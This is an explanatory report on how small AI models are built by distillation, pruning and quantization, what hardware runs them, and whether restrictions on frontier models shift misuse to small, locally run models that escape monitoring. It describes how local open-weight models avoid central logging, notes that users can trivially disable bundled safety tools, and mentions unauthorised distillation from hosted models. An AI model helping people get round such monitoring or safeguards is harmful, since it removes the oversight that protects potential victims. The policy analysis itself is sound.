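# Small distilled AI models in wide use with little oversight: do limits on frontier models shift risk to them?

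## How a large AI model is made into a small one

Among AI models that generate text, frontier models are the most capable general-purpose ones at a given date, and they run on racks of specialised chips in data centres. Small models run on a laptop, a phone or a single consumer graphics card, and developers usually build them with the help of larger models. Proposals to put strict limits on frontier models therefore raise the question of whether development and misuse would move to small ones. The answer depends partly on how small models get their abilities and what hardware they need.

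### Parameters, training and running

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A chatbot's reply takes hundreds of these rounds.

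Training sets the parameters, which start as random numbers. In the first phase, called pre-training, the developer feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Pre-training Apertus 8B, an openly documented Swiss model with 8 billion parameters, took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP over 15 trillion tokens, according to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026). Shorter phases of training on example conversations and on tasks with a checkable result then turn the text predictor into an assistant. Further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning.

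Running a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, since each new token needs only one pass through the parameters. But the parameters normally have to be in memory that the processor can read quickly, so the amount of such memory in a machine usually determines whether it can run a given model.

### Distillation from the teacher's probabilities

A developer can train a small model from scratch or use distillation, in which a large model (the "teacher") supplies some or all of the training signal for the small one (the "student"). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the classic version, which trains the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the possible answers, including the wrong ones. For example, a network that classifies photographs may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage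 truck, but a far smaller probability of being a carrot. These probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other, which is missing from an ordinary label that records only the right answer.

Those small probabilities are so close to zero, however, that they barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues' solution was to soften them. If the teacher's score for class *i* is *zᵢ*, its probability is

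$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *T* is the "temperature", normally 1. Suppose the scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 1. At *T* = 1 the probabilities come out at 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%. At *T* = 5 they are 65%, 24% and 11%. The order is the same, but the student now gets a usable signal about the lower places.

During training, the teacher processes each example at a high temperature to produce "soft targets". The student processes the same example at the same temperature, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. When the developer knows the right answer, a second term in the objective, with a much lower weight, pushes the student towards it at a temperature of 1. (The soft targets' effect on the parameters shrinks roughly with 1/*T*², where *T* is the temperature, so the developer multiplies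 the soft-target term by *T*² to keep the two terms in balance.) After training, the student runs at the usual temperature of 1.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. At first it missed many of the 3s in the test, mostly because it had learned to treat a 3 as very improbable. After the researchers corrected the single setting responsible, using the value that worked best on the test itself, the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

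The same idea carries over to text, where the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on an earlier family of small models, gives the objective for one position in a text:

$$L = -\sum_{w} t(w)\,\log s(w)$$

Here *w* ranges over the possible next tokens, and *t*(*w*) and *s*(*w*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to *w* given the same preceding text. Training adjusts the student to minimize *L*, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

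A teacher model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which can contain 100,000 tokens or more, so developers keep only part of its output. Panferov and colleagues distilled Apertus 8B into students of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, storing the teacher's 256 highest probabilities at each position in the text. For 1.7 trillion tokens, this filled about 1.5 petabytes of disk after compression. Generating the stored data took 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, and training all three students took about 3 × 10²² more. Together that is under 12% of the compute used to pre-train the teacher. This saving matters for any law that applies above a set level of training compute, because the law must specify whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total.

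### Distillation from written answers

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's scores, but a simpler method needs only its text. The developer asks the teacher many questions, collects the answers along with any written-out reasoning, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to reproduce the rest token by token, as in ordinary training.

The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. R1 was a large "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each reasoning problem from a version of R1 still in training and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. It added about 200,000 samples covering writing, factual questions and similar material. DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download,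 on all 800,000 or so samples. These models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems, and R1 solved 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained a base model of the same size without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. That model solved 47.0%. Even the student with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9%, while GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model that did not reason at length, solved 9.3%. This last comparison favors the student because competition mathematics is the kind of task where long reasoning helps, and it doesn't show what the student failed to learn.

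The method needs only text, so anyone who can query a hosted model (one that its operator runs as a service) can attempt it, even without permission. *What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) recounts accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic that Chinese developers had done so without permission.

### A small model of 2026

Developers now combine these methods. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 29.6 billion parameters, for use as an agent on consumer hardware. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Muse Glimmer's teacher was Muse Spark, a larger model that Meta describes as frontier-class. Meta's account, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), explains the training method in unusual detail.

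Meta recorded Muse Spark's top 256 scores for each token of the training text. For the first 95% of pre-training, Meta trained the student model only to match Muse Spark's distribution. The last 5% used ordinary next-token training to correct the bias from keeping only 256 scores. Two intermediate phases added synthetic reasoning examples and records of tool use, and increased the amount of text the student can handle at once to 128,000 tokens.

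Meta then fine-tuned the student on transcripts that the teacher, Muse Spark, had produced during its own reinforcement learning. It kept only transcripts with a high enough reward and dropped any that revealed the teacher's identity, so that the student would not adopt that identity. Next came on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts a task itself and the teacher supplies probabilities at every step of the attempt. This gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it does not get from copying good transcripts. Meta found that this stage made the reinforcement learning that followed more productive.

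Google's Gemma 4, a family of five models with up to 31 billion parameters, was probably also made by distillation. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes its pre-training only as similar to that of the previous generation. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained every model in that generation by distillation, using 256 sampled teacher scores per token, and distilled again from a large teacher after pre-training.

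### Pruning and quantization

In pruning, the developer deletes the parts of a large model that seem to contribute least, such as whole layers, and retrains what remains, usually by distillation. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral made its current family of small models this way, cutting an existing model to 14 billion parameters, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, with a round of distillation at each size. Cutting in stages appears to help. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), a model cut from 15 billion parameters to 8 billion and then to 4 billion scored 12% better on a broad knowledge test than one cut directly to 4 billion. But heavy pruning can do lasting damage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that a public model with half its layers removed kept only 49% of the original's score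 in grade-school mathematics, even after distillation on about 94 billion tokens.

Quantization keeps all of a model's parameters but stores each one less precisely. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter, which quantization can reduce to four. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into blocks of, say, 32 or 128 and stores a scale factor with each block to spread the 16 values over that block's range.

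Rounding reduces a model's performance surprisingly little if the developer does it carefully. Over 15 benchmarks, Muse Glimmer averaged 75.7% at 16 bits, and the two compressed versions that Meta chose, both at roughly 4 to 6 bits, averaged 75.6% and 74.8%. For Gemma 4, Google also simulates the rounding during training, which lets the parameters adjust to it. Combining compression techniques is riskier. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that using one 4-bit format with one simple pruning rule ruined the model in all 16 combinations tested, although the output still looked fluent.

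### What fits on which machine

The memory that a model's parameters take up follows from a short formula:

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 4 GB at 4 bits. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version fits |
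|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | A phone |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A high-end phone or an ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A laptop or consumer graphics card with 24 to 32 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |

These figures are minimums. Quantized files also contain the scale factors, and developers tend to keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision, which is why the larger of Meta's two compressed versions takes 19.65 GB. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Google's memory guide for Gemma 4 adds 20% for loading overhead, not counting the extra memory needed for long inputs. On a phone, the operating system and other apps use memory too.

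Some developers go well below 4 bits per parameter. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 18 GB in a good 4-bit version. PrismML's smallest version uses about 1.1 bits per parameter and takes 3.9 GB, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. PrismML did not train the underlying model, Qwen3.6 27B, but once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can decide how far to compress it.

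### Total and active parameters

An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every layer's parameters to compute each token. Much of a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, consists of parallel blocks called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it contains, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic a reply takes, while the total count determines how much memory the model needs.

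One member of the Gemma 4 family has 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. It does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of 4 billion, but according to Google's guide, all 26 billion must be in memory for it to run at full speed, which takes 14.4 GB at 4 bits. The gap between arithmetic and memory is much wider in the largest open-weight models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at a trillion parameters with 32 billion active. It needs about as much arithmetic per token as Muse Glimmer, but storing it takes a server. Anyone can download Kimi K2.6, but few people own a machine that could hold it, so an open-weight model is not necessarily a small one. When memory is scarce, a dense design may be the better choice. Meta compared the two designs with memory fixed at 32 GB and found that dense models made two to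 two and a half times better use of training compute.

Researchers define "small" differently. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) puts small language models at hundreds of millions to a few billion parameters. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, tests nine models for local use, the largest with 3 billion parameters. In this report, a small model has fewer than about 30 billion parameters in total and can run on a laptop, a phone or one consumer graphics card. This wider definition includes the models that now give people the most capability on their own hardware. Muse Glimmer falls just inside it, the largest Gemma 4 model is on the boundary, and Kimi K2.6 is far outside, regardless of how many of its parameters are active.

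A model can also meet only one half of that definition. *Millie 2* (2026) presents a mixture-of-experts model that runs on phones but, with 177 billion parameters, is not small by parameter count. Its main file is 56.3 GB, more than four times the iPhone's 12 GB of memory. The developers changed how the model selects experts and retrieves earlier text, so that the phone can stream the model instead of holding all of it in memory. If the technique spreads, parameter counts will become a poorer guide to what a phone can run.

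## The argument that restrictions shift risk to small models

The worry about limits on frontier models is mainly about oversight, since people might switch to models whose use nobody monitors. A model's size is only loosely related to how closely its use is monitored. Discussions of the subject often conflate four properties. Separating them first helps because the argument and the main reply to it rest on different ones.

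### Small, open-weight, local and unmonitored

"Small" refers only to a model's size, and "open-weight" only to whether anyone can download its parameters. A local model runs on hardware that its user or the user's organisation controls, unlike a hosted model. A model's use is unmonitored when nobody logs and checks what people ask the model.

These properties tend to occur together, though the overlap is far from complete. Developers publish the parameters of many small models, small models are the easiest to run at home, and usually nobody monitors how people use the models they run at home.

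| Model and setting | Small | Open-weight | Local | Who could monitor its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, through a cloud service | No | Yes | No | The service's operator |
| GLM-5.2, on a company's own servers | No | Yes | Yes | The company |
| Apple's on-device models | Yes | No | Yes | In general, only the device's owner |
| A small model, hosted with full logging | Yes | Either | No | The service's operator |
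| DeepSeek-R1, on a hospital's server | No | Yes | Yes | The hospital |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, according to the company's page *GLM 5*. At 4 bits per parameter it needs at least 372 GB of memory, far more than a laptop has. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a profile of the model, ranked it third on a general index of ability among all models then available, open or closed. Anyone may download it and use it commercially. NVIDIA also offers it as a hosted trial service under its own terms, so the same model can run either on a service whose operator can monitor its use or on private hardware where no outside party can.

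Apple announced two small on-device models in June 2026, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. Apple keeps their parameters private and supplies guardrail models that screen for sensitive content, but it has no central log of requests handled on the device. Apple's larger models run on servers, and Apple designed that service so that nobody, including Apple, stores users' data, so hosting a model doesn't guarantee that anyone monitors it.

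Hosting a small model with full logging is technically straightforward. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's hospital that built much the same system with larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Microsoft ran the models and kept no conversations, while the hospital stored conversation logs and access records in its own encrypted database. The same logging would work with a small model.

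Local models can have oversight too. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at University Hospital Bonn that ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on one server with eight data-centre chips. The hospital's information security officer required a live audit, its data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, and staff had to complete a course before logging in. In Japan, Hokkaido University Hospital has run an even larger open-weight model inside its closed network since September 2026, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026). Hospitals that run open models can also log every prompt and output in a tamper-evident store, as *A review for navigating the trade-offs* notes.

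The Bonn controls mostly protect patients' data, however, and would be less help in catching an employee who misused the model. The works council, which represents staff, agreed to the system only on the condition that the hospital collect no usage statistics for monitoring employees. Even so, the hospital controls the server and the people who use its model do not, whereas someone who runs a model on a laptop controls the machine and can switch off any logging.

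### The argument in five premises

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Restrictions make frontier models less useful to some people.
2. Many of these people move to small models that they would not otherwise have used.
3. Those small models get less oversight than the frontier models they replace.
4. The small models can still do serious harm.
5. The harm added in this way exceeds the harm that the restrictions prevent.

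Premises 1 to 4 support only the conclusion that restrictions move some risk to small models. A government could accept this and still think the restrictions worthwhile. The stronger conclusion, that restrictions make the world less safe overall, also requires premise 5.

"Restrictions" include refusals by a hosted model, identity checks, delayed releases and limits on training compute, and some of these barely affect ordinary users. People who do give up on a frontier model can also switch to another large model instead of a small one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff who did this by switching to GLM-5.2. Such a switch fits premise 1 and takes the user outside the oversight of the frontier model's developer, but it does not support premise 2, because GLM-5.2 is about 25 times the maximum size for a small model.

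Premises 2 and 4 also leave a gap, because the people who switch to small models may not be the people who would do harm. Most users of any model are ordinary businesses and individuals, and if they switch to a small model for drafting emails, misuse does not increase. A criminal who wants to avoid monitoring has a reason to use a local model whether or not frontier models become more restricted, and restrictions do not displace someone who would have used a small model anyway. To connect the two premises, a proponent has to identify would-be misusers who currently put up with a monitored frontier model and would leave it if it became less useful. Otherwise, the harm has to come from accidents or careless use by ordinary users.

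Premise 3 is easiest to support when the small model is open-weight and runs on an individual's own machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is generally no way to monitor such models centrally, and that users can trivially disable any separate safety tools that come with them. The premise is much weaker for a small model that someone else hosts.

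Premise 4 also depends on more than a model's size. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that consumer hardware is already enough for many harmful campaigns. Some researchers also think much of the danger comes from outside the model. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, September 2026) quotes the computer scientist Hanna Foerster on the "harness", the software that lets a model open files, run code and act by itself. A modest model with such tools may do more damage than a more capable one that can only answer questions.

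Premise 5 is a comparison, and a little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Take a group of people who would misuse a frontier model, and suppose a restriction removes their access to it. A share *d* of them move to a small model and the rest give up. Let *H_F* be the average harm each could do with the frontier model if nobody intervened, and *m_F* the share of that harm that refusals and monitoring prevent. *H_S* and *m_S* are the same quantities for the small model. The restriction then increases total harm if

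$$d \, H_S (1 - m_S) > H_F (1 - m_F)$$

As an illustration, suppose the small model enables a tenth as much harm as the frontier model, has no oversight, and attracts everyone who loses access. The restriction then increases total harm only if oversight of the frontier model was already preventing more than 90% of the harm it would otherwise enable. If half of those users switch and the other half give up, the threshold rises to 95%. The argument is therefore stronger when frontier models are already better safeguarded.

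The inequality leaves out accidents and effects on what developers build. Extra demand for small models might encourage developers to make better ones, which would then be available to everyone. But small models get much of their ability from larger teacher models, as Muse Glimmer did from Muse Spark, so a limit on training frontier models could also hold back the next generation of small ones.

### The counter-argument from lower capability

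Defenders of restrictions can accept that users will move to small models and be watched less closely there, but argue that these models have less dangerous ability, so there is less to oversee. Chemical engineers reason similarly when they prefer storing less of a toxic substance to guarding a large stock, an approach called inherent safety. The strong form of this argument denies premise 4 by claiming that small models cannot cause serious harm. A milder form accepts that they can cause some, but denies premise 5 on the grounds that the same person could have done more harm with a frontier model.

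*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a theory that partly supports this reply. In this theory, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute, and each dollar buys more performance every year as chips and algorithms improve. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they stay ahead, and dangerous abilities should appear first in their models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

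The time limit matters because a model can be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target whichever models are best at the moment from policies that target a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the US power grid. The cost of reaching a fixed level keeps falling. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

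The counter-argument therefore holds for a particular harm only during the capability lag, the time between when a frontier model first gains the relevant ability and when a small model matches it. Toner calls the similar gap before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. A restriction that lengthens the buffer could be useful even if it doesn't fully contain the ability. Toner supports limited delays for this reason, but opposes trying to stop the spread indefinitely. She also warns that the buffer may be too short.

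Researchers disagree about whether the largest models will keep their lead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a mathematical model with diminishing returns to compute, in which the relative advantage of very large AI models shrinks over time. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to stay ahead unless performance hits a ceiling. The disagreement matters less for harms that require only a fixed level of capability, since that capability spreads in both accounts. It matters more for defence, because developers who stay ahead could use their better models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues caution that this may not work in biology, where attack could be much easier than defence.

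The claim that restrictions backfire requires evidence that would-be misusers switch to small models because of a restriction, and that they do more harm with an unmonitored small model than they did with a frontier model that had safeguards. The counterargument that small models are less capable requires evidence that they lack the ability needed for a given harm, and that they will continue to lack it for as long as the restriction has to work. Poor test results for today's small models would establish only that they lack the ability now.

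### Who holds which view

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, similarly argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a "governed" alternative reduces visibility but does not reduce risk in proportion, because demand moves to informal use that institutions do not see, to foreign cloud services and to providers outside Western regulation. If governments pair restrictions with monitored, subsidised cloud access, Gomes expects more people to stay where auditing is possible, although those set on evading oversight would still leave. Gomes would prefer to allow open weights and build verification into the chips that run them.

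The paper's evidence for displacement is indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, which shows that buyers evade export controls, but those buyers wanted data-centre hardware. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said that their organisations suspected or had evidence of staff using prohibited public AI tools. This is a kind of displacement, but public AI tools are often hosted services that run large models. Gomes also cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face and free programs that run compressed models on home computers. These show that an alternative exists, but not that restrictions led anyone to use it.

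The paper also concerns a different restriction, limits on open-weight models, whereas the five premises concern limits on frontier models that lead people to use small open-weight models instead. The same mechanism could apply, but most of the evidence does not carry over. Gomes accepts that access limits, licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities or specific threats, and concludes only that displacement "may" offset this gain where no governed alternative exists. Gomes also concedes that governments could abuse controls built into chips, and that older chips without them would stay in use for years.

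Others doubt restrictions for reasons that have little to do with model size. In Hall's article, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica questions whether limits on American developers could keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that restricting access gains a few months at most and that governments should invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They allow that restrictions might help in the short run. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The letter warns of displacement from one country to another. The signatories also acknowledge that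 a developer loses control of a model's parameters after releasing them.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) identified Anthropic as the industry's clearest public sceptic of open-weight models at the frontier. In July 2026 Anthropic published a reply to the letter by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He agreed that open-weight models are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw, but opposed banning them and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones. This policy is close to the counter-argument. The exemption would depend on what a model can do, so a small model that became capable enough would lose it.

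## Cost, speed and privacy as reasons to use small models

The second premise of the argument applies only to people who move to a small model because of a restriction. Many others choose small models because they are cheap, answer quickly, work without an internet connection or keep data in-house. These people would choose them even if frontier models had no limits. Data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these motives explain much of the demand, although the surveys and usage records do not separate the two groups.

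### Price and response time

A model with a tenth as many active parameters needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic per token, so a chip can serve more requests and each one costs less. Operators of hosted models usually charge per token, at separate rates for input and output, and competition leads them to pass much of the saving on to customers.

Prices can differ greatly between models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of hosted models through one account. In the week of 13 April 2026, open-weight models processed 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for only 15.3% of spending, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Customers therefore paid about a fifth as much per token, on average, for open-weight models as for closed ones. But many open-weight models on OpenRouter are large, so customers don't necessarily need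 a small model to get a lower price.

Response time depends on size for a similar reason. When a model answers one user at a time, the machine has to read all the active parameters from memory for every token, which sets a ceiling on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{bytes read from memory per second}}{\text{bytes of active parameters}}$$

A laptop that reads 100 GB per second can generate at most 25 tokens a second with a dense model of 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, because it must read all 4 GB of the model for each token. With 30 billion parameters, the limit is about 7. Compression raises the limit by reducing the number of bytes to read. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) gives a speed of about 44 tokens a second on a laptop for a model with 27 billion parameters compressed to 3.9 GB.

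The pattern also holds in data centres, but less strongly, because operators spread large models over several chips. The investor Tunguz lists 18 milliseconds per token for an older Llama model with 7 billion parameters and 47 milliseconds for one with 70 billion. At those speeds, a 200-token reply would take 3.6 and 9.4 seconds respectively. According to Red Hat (2026), Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company uses Alibaba's Qwen because it is faster and cheaper than OpenAI's models. Qwen models come in many sizes, however, and he doesn't specify one in the remark.

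Small models are most attractive for short, repetitive tasks, where a frontier model's wider abilities add little. Cersosimo tested nine models on 1,085 multiple-choice questions of this kind, such as whether a message is urgent or which email addresses appear in a passage. The best model, with 3 billion parameters, got 75.67% right and took 0.093 seconds per answer. Fine-tuning then raised its accuracy by almost 27 percentage points on 108 questions held back from training. That gain probably overstates the benefit, since Cersosimo generated the whole set from 158 basic questions, and the held-back questions must often have resembled the training ones. But a business that sorts its own support messages is in a similar position, because its future messages will resemble its past ones.

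### Offline use, private data and fixed versions

Without an internet connection, people can use only models that run locally, and these must be small to fit on the devices they carry. Computer Weekly's *Why SLMs could be a big deal for businesses* mentions Stanford's Smile Plug, which runs small models on Raspberry Pi devices (very cheap single-board computers) for teaching without internet access. Limits on hosted frontier models don't affect classrooms that can't connect to them.

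Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, whatever its size. A company that runs the model itself has more control over where its data is kept and who uses it, as a source quoted by ITPro points out. University Hospital Bonn got this control with a very large model, which needed a data-centre server. A small law firm can get the same control with a laptop if a small model is good enough for the task.

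In Computer Weekly, the consultant Silvia Lehnis says an advantage of local models is that users' data do not go to an online application for "central logging and monitoring". This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents a model's operator from noticing misuse. People who switch to local models for privacy therefore leave the frontier developer's monitoring, as the third premise claims, but not because of a restriction.

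Some users want a model that stays the same, and downloaded parameters do not change. The operator of a hosted model can update or retire it, and a business that has tested the model for a particular job must then test the replacement. *A running list of reasons to move to open source*, by mezark, includes control over upgrades, though it reads as sales material. The CUNY AI Lab, at the City University of New York, runs nearly all its applications on open-weight models, which it says cost a fraction of what the leading proprietary ones do and free it from depending on any single lab. Large open-weight models offer the same stability, but a small one costs less to keep running for years.

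### Downloads by model size

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, which counts downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses these counts to track about 1,500 leading text-generating models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models of every type and counts at most one download per user per day. Hugging Face also gives figures in its own review of 2026, which theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* discusses.

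| Analysis | Models counted | Period | Finding on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 text generators | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 75% of downloads under 10 billion parameters |
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 of all types | June 2020 to August 2025 | Median download in 2025: 406 million parameters |
| theCUBE Research | All that state a parameter count | All time, to August 2026 | 83% of downloads under 1 billion, about 1% above 100 billion |

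The results differ mainly because the analyses count different things. The broader counts include embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. It cannot generate text, so nobody would use it in place of a frontier model. A community post on Hugging Face about the 50 most downloaded publishers gives an even higher share for models under 1 billion parameters, 92%, but that figure also covers every type of model.

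Lambert and Brand's figure is the most useful one here because it excludes embedding models. In their data, models under 10 billion parameters account for 75% of downloads, so the share for models under 30 billion must be at least that high. The largest group, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, accounts for 33.8%.

Automatic downloads inflate these download counts. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a program developers use to run models, downloads a model with 125 million parameters whenever its own software tests run. Small models are convenient for such tests, so their counts are inflated more. There are also more small models to download, which raises their combined total. In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) compared the typical top-ten model in each size group and found that those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads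 as those above 100 billion. It attributes the preference for smaller models to cost, latency and the hardware people have.

Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve thousands of employees with it. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) repeats the platform's warning that downloads do not measure private deployments or use through hosted services.

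Downloads of repackaged models are a better sign of use on personal computers. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 16.4% of downloads to versions prepared by a community for LM Studio, a program for running models on a home computer, and 2.6% to versions prepared by another group for Apple's chips. These downloaders probably meant to run a model on their own machines, but the counts don't show whether they wanted privacy, saved money or had met a refusal elsewhere.

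Downloads are also growing fast. Lambert and Brand's total rose sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. The typical downloaded model stayed small. Longpre and colleagues found that the median size rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, while the mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion because some users adopted very large open-weight models. Small models gained users as the whole field expanded.

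### Usage on OpenRouter

Records of actual use are less favourable to small models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They could see the timing and volume of requests but not the text. Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share, while medium (15 to 70 billion) and large models gained.

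Use of small models may have grown even as their share fell. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). With that much growth, a category of models could lose most of its share and still process far more text than before. OpenRouter's data also leaves out models run locally. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, and that their total use may have grown. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, published by Mozilla.ai, makes this omission its main objection to the finding of a falling share.

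Even so, in the OpenRouter data, customers who use hosted models, and so don't need to fit a model into their own memory, increasingly choose medium or large open-weight models. If a restriction made frontier models less attractive to them, a small model would not be the obvious next choice. Role-play makes up more than half of open-model use, which hints at another motive. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that lighter content filters are part of the appeal, though they did not ask users.

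### What developers say in surveys

The main surveys of people's reasons cover open models of any size. The research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 who were adding AI functions to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, which suggests that many developers add an open model without giving up a closed one. Of those using open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models.

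Mozilla names cost and privacy as developers' top reasons for choosing models. The survey could show how many developers wanted to avoid restrictions only if it offered that answer, and SlashData's summary doesn't list the possible answers. The result therefore supports the importance of cost and privacy but doesn't rule out avoiding refusals as a lesser motive. Respondents may also be reluctant to tell a surveyor that they wanted a model that would not refuse them.

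An earlier survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm, covered more than 700 technology leaders and developers in 41 countries. *Open source in the age of AI* reports that 63% of respondents said their organisations used an open model. According to *Open source technology in the age of AI*, 60% said open tools cost less to implement and 46% said they cost less to maintain, while 48% said proprietary tools delivered value faster. Performance and ease of use were the main reasons for satisfaction with open models. These results are consistent with organisations choosing open models for ordinary commercial reasons. But the cost figures are respondents' opinions, and the answers about open models also cover models far too large to run on a laptop.

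### Models that come with a device

Some people have a small model on their device without having chosen one. Apple builds its two on-device models into its operating systems. Google includes Gemini Nano on recent Android phones and in the desktop version of its Chrome browser. The first two versions of Nano, from December 2023, had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Microsoft includes Phi Silica, which has 3.3 billion parameters, on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a dedicated AI chip.

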